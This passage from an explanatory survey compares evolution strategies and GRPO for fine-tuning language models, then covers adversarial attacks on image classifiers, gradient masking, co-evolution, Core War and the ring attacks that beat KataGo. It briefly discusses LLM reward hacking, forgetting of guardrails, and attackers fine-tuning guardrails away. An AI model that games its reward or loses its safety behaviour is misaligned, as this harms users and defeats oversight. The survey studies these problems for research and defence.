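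The argument works for exploits that sit on a narrow peak, but nothing in the mathematics makes exploits narrow. If the plateau of height 6 in the earlier example were the hack and the peak of height 10 the honest solution, ES would favour the hack. An exploit that works in many slightly different ways is probably broad. GenProg's empty list, for instance, passed the sorting test without the program having to do anything precise. The smoothed objective still contains only the reward, so ES cannot distinguish a broad exploit from a broad solution.

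The experiment is small, with one model, one reward, a handful of questions and four runs per setting. GRPO also avoided hacking when the penalty was slightly larger, and it lost no reward. The experiment supports only the claim that ES needed less tuning to avoid this particular hack.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Abdi and colleagues also tested how training affected an ability it did not reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The ES weights had also moved about 1,000 times as far from the original model as the GRPO weights had. HellaSwag was the only earlier skill they tracked, so it is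 unclear how general the loss was.

Hoy and colleagues broadened the test by training models on four tasks in a row. When ES ran for 300 steps per task, performance on the earlier tasks dropped clearly. With 100 steps, the larger Qwen model's performance dropped less, though its Countdown accuracy still fell from about 75% to 65% on average by the end. The accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights fell from 37% to 20% under ES but stayed at about 40% under GRPO. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Qwen model lost 3.7 points under ES and gained 0.8 under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, scores rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO.

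Their explanation goes back to the luck in the covariance. Most of the 4 billion weights have almost no effect on a given task. For such a weight, the score-weighted average of 30 random numbers is simply another random number, so the weight takes a small random step each round. Over $T$ rounds, a network with $d$ weights of this kind wanders a distance given by

$$\operatorname{E}\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

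With their settings ($\alpha$ = 0.00075, $T$ = 100, $d$ = 4 billion, $N$ = 30), the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28. After all four tasks, with four times as many steps, the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.00. GRPO had moved only 1.84. Nearly all of the movement under ES was therefore a random walk, and useful learning accounted for a tiny part of it. In the first version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues had similarly noticed that the changes to most of their models were hard to tell from random ones.

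The wandering does not harm performance on the scored task, but a weight that has no effect on Countdown may matter for general knowledge or for refusing harmful requests. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. They infer this from the reward-hacking result and did not count refusals before and after training. The forgetting results suggest the opposite, since guardrails are among the earlier abilities that the score does not protect. Neither group that studied forgetting tested refusals.

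The low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment isn't enough to show that ES changes a model's other behaviour less than GRPO does. Hoy and colleagues also found a lower KL divergence for ES than for GRPO on the first task they trained (0.21 against 0.38), but over the whole sequence of tasks, ES changed the model's behaviour more on tasks it was not training. The change on those tasks averaged 0.53 times the change on the trained task for ES and 0.23 times for GRPO, with wide variation between runs.

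### Larger populations

One remedy is a larger population. According to the formula, a population 100 times as large would cut the random drift tenfold if the step size and the number of steps stayed the same. This requires perturbations that take little compute. Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues set out to provide them in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) with a method called EGGROLL.

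The weights of a layer form a matrix, and a full perturbation of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes almost 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ with $r$ columns each, and uses

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^{\top}$$

With $r$ = 1, this takes only 8,192 random numbers. Each perturbation then has rank 1, but the update adds up many of them. The total can have full rank once $N$ times $r$ exceeds the smaller side of the matrix, as it did in all the main experiments.

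In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that the shortcut's simplest perturbations add only 0.098% to the sampling noise of ordinary ES, for a matrix 4,096 wide and a score that changes linearly near the current weights. They also proposed a variant that needs one test per perturbation instead of two. In 14 fine-tuning experiments with models of up to 14 billion weights, the variant did better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none. These results make large populations more practical. They don't establish whether large populations also reduce forgetting, because the formula predicts how far the weights move, not which abilities suffer.

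Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), a post by Qiu about his group's follow-up work, gives a reason why a population of 30 can work. Only a few of the billions of directions seem to affect performance on a task, so many random perturbations point partly along a useful one. This fits the random-walk account, in which nearly all the other directions are flat.

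### Tolerance to weight changes and resistance to attacks

Qiu and colleagues go further than Lehman and colleagues by claiming that tolerance to noise in the weights makes models more robust to adversarial attacks and harder to compromise through later fine-tuning. Their experiments on puzzles, mathematics and conciseness do not test this claim, and neither do the walking-robot experiment or the two studies of forgetting.

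There is reason to doubt that it would, because an attack through the prompt changes the input, not the weights. Robustness to one kind of change does not imply robustness to the other, as the first section showed.

Later fine-tuning does change the weights, so the claim is more plausible there. But an attacker who fine-tunes a model to remove its guardrails chooses the direction of the change, whereas ES prepares a model only for random directions. Hoy and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.0015, which puts each perturbed copy about 95 units from the centre of the cloud. Because that distance is spread over 4 billion dimensions, the copy typically moves only 0.0015 units along any particular direction. In their results, GRPO moved the model 1 unit in a well-chosen direction, more than 600 times as far, which was enough to raise Countdown accuracy from about 20% to 75%. A model could therefore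 pass nearly every random test in the cloud and still behave completely differently after a small weight change in a deliberately chosen direction.

A developer who wants a particular safety property can also include it in the score. In one follow-up that Cognizant AI Lab describes, researchers rewarded models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights for matching their confidence to whether their answers were right. According to the post, confidence rose for correct answers and fell for wrong ones. In principle, a developer could likewise score each perturbed copy on how well it resists attacks. The smoothing would then favour weights whose neighbours also resist those attacks, but the developer would still need to test the model on held-out attacks to find out whether it resists any others.

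## Evolving image classifiers that resist altered images

An attacker who chooses the direction of a change can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. This is true of changes to a network's inputs as well as its weights, and researchers usually study it in image classifiers. A group at the University of Coimbra recently tried to evolve classifiers that would resist such attacks through their design alone. Their best network withstood the attack used in selection almost half the time, but hardly ever withstood a slightly better attack.

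### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly to make a classifier err, although people usually see no difference. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The attacker is typically allowed to change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes one ordinary network for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

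Such small changes are enough because an image has so many values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change each one by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by 0.017. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its multiplier, the total moves by 0.96, which is 55 times as far.

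The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) applies the same trick to a neural network. It computes how the network's error $L$ would change with each colour value, and then moves every value by the full limit $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y$ its correct label. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is stronger. It takes many small steps, recomputes the slope after each one, and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit.

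*Adversarial training*, the standard defence, trains the network on such images. It looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the error low even after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\right)\right]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum by generating new attacks on the current network at every training step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training iteration by nine.

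### How NERO-Net builds and mutates a network

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) evolves a network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them. Ordinary gradient-based training then sets each candidate's weights.

A candidate's genome is an ordered list of units. Between one and 30 of them extract features from the image, up to five more help to classify it, and a final unit holds the training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. A grammar specifies which settings each unit can have, such as the number of filters in a layer. The genome also records where each layer gets its input. A feature layer can take input from any of the five layers before it and may skip the one immediately before.

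A mutation can add, copy or remove a layer, add or remove a connection, randomly choose a new value for a setting, or increase the training time. Copying a layer is the most likely structural change, at 35%, because the group wanted to encourage repeated modules. If a mutation leaves a layer with no outgoing connection, the program attaches it to a random later layer.

Each generation has one parent and four mutated offspring, and the best of the five becomes the next parent. The researchers call this an evolutionary strategy, but unlike the method in the previous section, it does no averaging. They ran it five times for 100 generations each, starting from NSGA-Net, a design from an earlier evolutionary search. They chose NSGA-Net partly because it had been somewhat resistant to FGSM in previous tests.

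### Selecting with a weak attack

Each candidate trained on 43,000 images, and the program then calculated its fitness on 3,500 others. Fitness combines clean accuracy $C$, the share of unaltered images that the network gets right, with attacked accuracy $A$, the share of those correct answers that remain correct after an FGSM attack:

$$F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,C A}{C+\beta^2 A}=\frac{17}{\dfrac1A+\dfrac{16}{C}}\qquad\text{for }\beta=4$$

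This is a weighted harmonic mean in which clean accuracy has 16 times the weight of attacked accuracy. Very low values pull a harmonic mean down sharply, so an extra point of attacked accuracy still raises fitness more than an extra point of clean accuracy when $A$ is below a quarter of $C$. The best network in the search had a clean accuracy of 87.49% and an attacked accuracy of 33.25%, for a fitness of 0.798. At that level, another point of attacked accuracy would raise fitness less than half as much as another point of clean accuracy.

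The definition of $A$ has a loophole. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is right about a tenth of the time, but no alteration can change its answers, so its attacked accuracy is 100%. Some early trial runs converged on such networks, so the group penalised any network that gave the same answer for more than 90% of images. They also selected on clean accuracy alone until the population averaged 80%.

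Valentim and colleagues left adversarial training out of the evolutionary loop to learn what the architecture contributes by itself. If every candidate had trained on attacked images, they could not have separated the effect of the design from that of the training.

They chose FGSM partly because it takes little compute, and partly because they expected a stronger attack to push every candidate's accuracy under attack close to zero, leaving no differences to select on. This is a reasonable way to keep the search going, but it also means that the candidates hardly differed in resistance to strong attacks, the property that matters most. The covariance between fitness and that property in the Price equation could therefore only be tiny.

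### The winner under stronger attacks

During the search, the attacked accuracy of the best networks rose by more than 18 points. Progress was uneven because small mutations affected attacked accuracy less predictably than clean accuracy, so offspring inherited resistance to FGSM less reliably than skill at the task.

The researchers then retrained the overall winner and NSGA-Net ten times each and tested both on 10,000 images not used in the search. They did this once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. For the final check they used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attack rows in the table give the share of correctly classified images that the network still got right after the attack.

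| Training | Test | NSGA-Net (starting design) | NERO-Net winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Unaltered images | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary | FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary | PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered images | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial | FGSM | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| Adversarial | PGD, 20 steps | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |

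Selection against FGSM produced a network that resists that attack better, but the gain against PGD, which follows the same slope in smaller steps, was only 0.13 points. Valentim and colleagues write that calling the network robust would be misleading.

Adversarial training made both designs much more robust, but NSGA-Net scored higher in every row. The abstract of *NERO-Net* gives the evolved winner's "overall accuracy" against AutoAttack as 40%, but that figure excludes images the network misclassified before the attack. Counting all images, the winner scored 33.96%, compared with about 40% for the design that evolution had started from. The researchers suggest that the winner, with 26.72 million weights to NSGA-Net's 3.37 million, needed a different training recipe, but they have not yet tested this.

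The evolved design did better than NSGA-Net in one test, where the attacker's limit applied to the total size of the change across the image instead of to each colour value. After adversarial training, the evolved design kept 70.98% of its correct answers and NSGA-Net kept 60.79%. Selection had never used this kind of limit. But the gain comes from a single evolved design, and the test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both gradient-based, so it is weaker evidence than the full set would be.

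The search evaluated 2,000 networks, training each for 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 330 to 1,000 hours. Most of the best networks still hit the 30-minute cap, after an average of only about 50 passes through the data, compared with 350 in the final ordinary training.

### Gradient masking

A network may withstand an attack simply because the attack's search missed an input that fools it. Suppose an attacker can move a single input by up to 1 in either direction, and a move of $d$ leaves the classifier with a margin of $1-8d+8d^2$, where a positive margin means a correct answer. The slope at $d=0$ is negative, so both FGSM and PGD increase $d$. FGSM moves straight to $d=1$, where the margin is 1 again, so it fails. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches a margin of −0.5 on its first step and succeeds.

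If the classifier first rounds $d$ to the nearest 0.1, the margin becomes a staircase with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD doesn't move. Yet the weakness is as large as before, and a random guess between −1 and 1 would hit it 35% of the time. This is *gradient masking*, where the network has no useful slope for an attack to follow, so a test that relies on the slope will wrongly show it to be robust.

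In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. Using attacks designed to get around masking, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

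They also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradient beats one that has it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't help the attacker, or even unlimited changes leave some accuracy.

Random sampling works in the example above because there is only one dimension. With 3,072 dimensions, an attack needs some feedback. AutoAttack therefore includes Square Attack, a small gradient-free selection loop that alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.

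RobustBench includes a defence that changes the network's architecture so that only the strongest signals in each layer pass through. Its accuracy was 18.50% under the standard AutoAttack, but fell to 7.40% when testers restarted Square Attack 30 times and added one more gradient attack. An evolutionary search that scored candidates with gradient attacks could produce designs like this by chance and keep them.

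NERO-Net's winner doesn't have this problem in the strict sense. PGD defeats it almost every time after ordinary training, so its gradients are usable. Its FGSM score resembles the first half of the example, in which one large step misses a weakness that smaller steps find. After adversarial training, Square Attack and another late component of AutoAttack together lowered its accuracy by less than a further 0.1 points once the gradient attacks had run. The 40.40% therefore looks genuine, but the robustness came from adversarial training, and NSGA-Net gained more from the same training. Selection itself had mostly improved the score on a weak test, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

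AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took the best adversarially trained network and added an operation that removes small variations in its internal signals. It reported a record 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 73.71%. When testers used a smooth approximation of the operation to compute the slope, but still ran the real network, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

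This is why a fixed set of attacks is not enough. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues that calls for varied attacks, a check that each attack has finished its search, and attacks adapted to the particular defence. Some of this can be automated, as in *Auto-ART* (2026), which screens networks for a gap between the results of attacks with and without access to the gradient. But nobody can adapt an attack by hand to each of 2,000 candidates, so an evolutionary search will nearly always select on a weaker test than its final classifier should face.

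### Searching with adversarial training in the loop

In an earlier project, *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) instead put adversarial training inside their architecture search. To keep the computation manageable, they trained one large network that contained all the candidate designs. For each batch of images, they switched off a random set of connections, altered the images to fool the remaining network, and trained it on the altered images.

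Guo and colleagues then sampled 1,000 designs, trained each a little further, and tested them with PGD. The average accuracy was 50.3%, but some designs did much worse. The robust ones tended to have more connections. They used this and other patterns to choose a family of networks called RobNets, without breeding designs over generations.

After the same adversarial training, their best RobNet scored 52.57% under a 100-step PGD attack. DenseNet-121, the best hand-designed network they compared, scored 47.46% with somewhat more weights. In a separate test, they made the adversarial examples on a copy of each network. Every network scored higher than it had under direct attack, as expected if its gradients are usable. They did not try a gradient-free attack, and AutoAttack appeared only the following year.

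The two projects used similar adversarial training, so their results are roughly comparable. Under a 20-step PGD attack, NERO-Net's winner classifies about 38% of all test images correctly, and the best RobNet classifies 52.74% correctly. Size alone probably doesn't explain NERO-Net's lower score, because making one RobNet almost five times as large, with the same training recipe, raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

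A more likely explanation is that resistance to a weak attack after ordinary training poorly predicts robustness after adversarial training. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a related mismatch among networks without adversarial training, where designs from automated searches beat hand-made ones on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but lost to them under PGD. Valentim and colleagues leave open whether the best design under ordinary training is also the best under adversarial training. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey, describes a new benchmark of adversarially trained networks that could help answer this, because an older dataset covers the same family of designs after ordinary training.

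### The current level

Adversarially trained classifiers have improved a lot, but mostly for reasons other than architecture. On RobustBench in April 2026, the 2018 version of adversarial training scored 44.04% on altered images. The leading network scored 73.71%, and 93.68% on unaltered images. NERO-Net's 33.96% would rank near the bottom. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network, which has a conventional design, on 300 million synthetic images. Another project modified the architecture of an earlier leader and raised its score only from 70.69% to 71.07%.

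Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design and found that the adversarially trained ones were, on average, 7.59 points less accurate on such images.

More computing power will not close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about a billion times the computation they used. They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their network. From the answers, they estimate that people would also score only about 90% on the full attacked test set, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer look like the object they are labeled as. A classifier that identifies those images as a person would is therefore marked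 wrong.

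## Core War, StarCraft and Go agents tested against many opponents

NERO-Net's candidates all faced the same fixed attack. Letting the attacker improve too could give each generation of defenders a harder test. Researchers have mostly studied this in games, where the attacker is the other player and every match has a clear result. Their experiments show that a single current opponent is a poor test and that a collection of past opponents is usually a better one. But in Go, a program that had retrained against nine attackers in turn could still lose most of its games to a new attacker.

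### Change without progress

Suppose a developer breeds rock-paper-scissors players that each always make the same move, and keeps whichever one does best against the current champion. If the first champion plays rock, paper will replace it, then scissors, then rock again. Each new champion always beats the previous one, so the developer's chart shows only wins, even though the third replacement is identical to the first champion. Researchers call this *cycling*.

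Now add an all-rounder that wins 60% of its games against each of the other three. The developer will never keep it, because some specialist always beats the current champion 100% of the time. The all-rounder only has a chance if the developer saves the old champions in an archive and scores every candidate against all of them. Counting a draw as half a win, the scores against an archive with one player of each kind are:

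| Candidate | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Paper | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Scissors | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| All-rounder | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The archive has to be varied enough for this to work. If it contained only rock and paper, paper would average 75% and outscore the all-rounder.

The same problem occurs in *self-play*, where a program trains by playing against itself. DeepMind's 2019 post *AlphaStar*, about a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, describes how such a program can keep improving against its current self while losing the ability to beat an earlier version.

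In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) recommend scoring every candidate against the whole opposing population, so that it can't win by overfitting to a single rival. With 50 attackers and 50 defenders, this takes 2,500 matches per generation. But the current population, unlike an archive, doesn't include attackers that died out earlier, so a defender can lose its resistance to them and still get a perfect score.

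### Disengagement

Co-evolution can also stall through *disengagement*, which happens when one side wins so completely that scores no longer differ within either side. If every defender loses every match, they all score zero, so the covariance between fitness and any trait is also zero. The developer then has to pick the next parents at random, even if some defenders came much closer to surviving than others. Selection stalls among the attackers too, because they all have perfect scores, and one that has lost some of its skill through a bad mutation is as likely to be copied as the rest.

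An archive helps here because it contains weaker opponents from earlier rounds. Four defenders that all score 0% against the newest attacker might stop 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of an older attacker's attempts, and selection can act on those differences. NERO-Net used a weak attack for much the same reason, but its result showed that differences against an easy opponent may not matter against a hard one.

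Each champion added to an archive of opponents increases the number of matches. If all opponents count equally, each new one also makes up a smaller share of the test, so a dangerous new attacker may have little influence on which defenders survive.

### Evolving programs for Core War

The Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology is that organisms must keep adapting just to hold their position, because their competitors are adapting too. Agents in a co-evolution experiment also face opponents that keep changing, so their win rates against each other are a poor measure of progress, and researchers need to test them against opponents from outside the experiment.

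*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) had hundreds of outside opponents available because hobbyists have been writing programs for the game Core War since 1984. The programs, called warriors, fight inside a simulated computer with a circular memory of 8,000 cells. Each cell holds one instruction, and the warriors take turns executing one instruction each. The last warrior running wins. Code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own. One instruction, DAT, ends any process that tries to execute it. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, others make many copies of themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking. A warrior can also split into thousands of parallel processes, and it is eliminated only when all of them have crashed.

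The experiment builds a series of champions:

1. Start with one warrior, here written by a person.
2. Have a language model write new warriors and modify existing ones, and score each in battles against the previous champions.
3. Make the best one the champion of the round, add it to the archive without ever changing it again, and start the next round.

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, received a short manual for the programming language and a few classic warriors as examples. It did not receive the battle results, so all the feedback came from selection. Larger models did not do significantly better in early trials.

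Fitness depends on how long a warrior survives and how many others are still alive at the time. A battle between $N$ warriors that lasts $T$ steps has $N$ points to give out, spread evenly over the steps, and the surviving warriors share the points at each step:

$$F_i=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

Here $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if warrior $i$ is alive at step $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through the battle, it gets 0.5 points and the winner gets 1.5. If both survive to the end, they get one point each. In the main experiment, a new warrior met several past champions in the same battle, so it also gained points when the champions crashed one another. A warrior with a high score therefore might not be able to beat each champion alone.

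Within a round, the researchers used MAP-Elites to keep the population varied. This method sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. A new warrior competes only with the current occupant of its cell, so a mediocre warrior that behaves unusually can stay long enough to become the parent of a good one. When the researchers put all warriors into a single cell, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

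### Results against human-written warriors

The researchers first tried selection against a single fixed opponent. For each of 294 human-written warriors, they ran one round of 1,000 mutations to produce a specialist program that would beat it. For 283 of the 294 warriors, at least one specialist won or drew, but the average specialist did so against only 27.9% of them. That was still a large improvement over a warrior the language model wrote without any selection, which beat 1.7%, but most of the specialists' gains did not carry over to other opponents.

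The main experiment had 96 series, each starting from a different human-written warrior. Kumar and colleagues report results from 1,920 grids in the full runs, or 20 rounds per series if every series contributed equally. They varied how many past champions a new warrior had to face, from only the latest one up to ten. They then tested the champions in duels against 317 human-written warriors. Selection within a series had used at most one of these, its starting warrior.

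On average, champions beat or drew with a larger share of human-written warriors as the rounds went on. One strong champion beat 80.13% of them and beat or drew with 84.54%. The researchers picked it as an example of what the method can produce, so it doesn't show how good a typical champion was. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a post about the same project, presents the method as a way to get more robust programs without selecting them directly for their performance against human-written ones.

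Generality also rose in the series where new warriors faced only the latest champion, so testing against older champions was not necessary for progress. However, even these series used all the earlier champions as starting material for mutation, which probably limited forgetting. Testing new warriors against ten past champions instead of one did reduce cycling. It produced 77% fewer triplets of champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

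Selection also exposed flaws in the simulator. The group had to patch it because warriors written by the language model exploited edge cases, such as numbers that grew extremely large.

### Different code, similar behaviour

Champions from different series came to behave alike over the rounds. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its scores against the 317 human-written warriors. These scores became more similar across the 96 series, even though every series had started from a different program. The source code did not become more similar, probably because selection acts on what a program does, and many different programs can do nearly the same thing.

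Champions also changed less from round to round within each series, partly because the tenth champion faces mostly the same opponents as the ninth did. Separate series shared no opponents, so this can't explain the similarity between them, which the researchers had not expected. They describe this convergence as weak. It appears only in averages over many series, and their fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

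A developer might breed several defenders separately, hoping that an attack on one would fail against the others. The Core War result suggests that comparing their code would be a poor way to check this. The developer would have to compare how they perform against a wide range of attacks.

A simple statistical model, given a numerical summary of a warrior's source code, explained 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors that warrior could beat or draw with. The researchers suggest that such a model could screen candidates without running the battles. This screen would also be subject to Goodhart's law.

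The 317 human-written warriors are a good held-out test, but their programmers did not write them to beat these particular champions. An attacker that studies a finished champion for weaknesses could do much better, and the Core War results don't measure how a champion would fare against one.

### A league in StarCraft and teams of adversaries for robots

Earlier projects had already shown that several opponents are better than one. In StarCraft II, armies beat one another in a way that resembles rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a system trained in a league of three main agents, three "main exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Main agents played more often against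 the past opponents that beat them most, so they still met a dangerous new opponent often when the archive was large. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 players. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Agents with similar ratings can still differ in how easily a particular opponent beats them. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of an agent that also played against its past versions, but its win rate against the past version it found hardest averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that trained against past versions. The full system ranked above 99.8% of human players in anonymous online games. The researchers note that those games did not test it against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

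*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison with simulated robots, whose adversaries disturbed their movements. In the paper's example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or south. If a single adversary's wind is predictable, the robot learns to lean against it and may fall over when the wind stops. With several adversaries, it has to learn to walk carefully. The researchers trained robots against one, three or five adversaries. Robots trained against only one did very badly against adversaries from other training runs, while those trained against three did not. The researchers also tested the robots with friction levels that differed between body parts, which none of the adversaries could have produced directly. The table gives the average reward in these tests.

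| Simulated robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training with three adversaries worked better than training with one for all three robots, though only slightly for Ant, and five adversaries sometimes worked worse than three. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same, so each adversary got less practice when there were five. Training without adversaries, but with random changes to friction and mass, worked better than training with any number of adversaries for Hopper and Ant, but far worse for Half-Cheetah.

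Both projects used ordinary reinforcement learning, rather than breeding, to adjust the agents and their opponents, and the robot experiments never discarded an adversary for a low score. As with selection, though, the choice of opponents determines what the finished system can withstand.

### How a weak Go player beats a superhuman one

Go is a harder test of the idea because its best programs were already far stronger than any person. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attackers could look up which moves KataGo's network would favour in any position, but could not see its weights. During games, they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

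An untrained attacker would lose every game and learn little from the results, which is another case of disengagement. The group therefore started with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. They then let KataGo look further ahead before each move, which is usually measured in "visits", the steps in its search through possible continuations.

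The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, mostly by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The group blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The group trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a different attack that also worked on the unpatched version.

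The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring by surrounding it completely. KataGo seems unable to detect the threat to the ring. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

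Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger, which would make self-play safer for very strong programs. Wang and colleagues found that this cycle persisted despite KataGo's strength. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but it apparently never learned to try this attack and so never had to defend against it.

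A Go expert in the group learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The same attacker, unchanged, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have used the strategy against several more. Choosing the safest of these programs would therefore not have removed the weakness.

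### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo-like programs could become resistant. They looked at three defences:

- **Prepared positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
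- **Repeated attack and retraining.** The group retrained KataGo against the ring attacker, trained the attacker against the new version, and continued in this way for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns. Perhaps such a network judges rings badly because it can't see them whole. The group trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of top professionals when given enough search.

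Both kinds of retraining worked against the attackers they used. The original ring attacker won none of its 50 games against a KataGo version trained on prepared positions, even when that version used only 32 visits. But the group then trained new attackers against each defended program, usually by training an older attacker further.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
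| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring attack, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
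| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position prevents KataGo from taking back a stone it needs. All the other attackers in the table used some version of the ring. Training the gift attacker took 6% of the computation used to train its opponent, and the separately trained ring attacker took less than 5%.

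The vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging positions that its games don't test.

### What the archive did for KataGo

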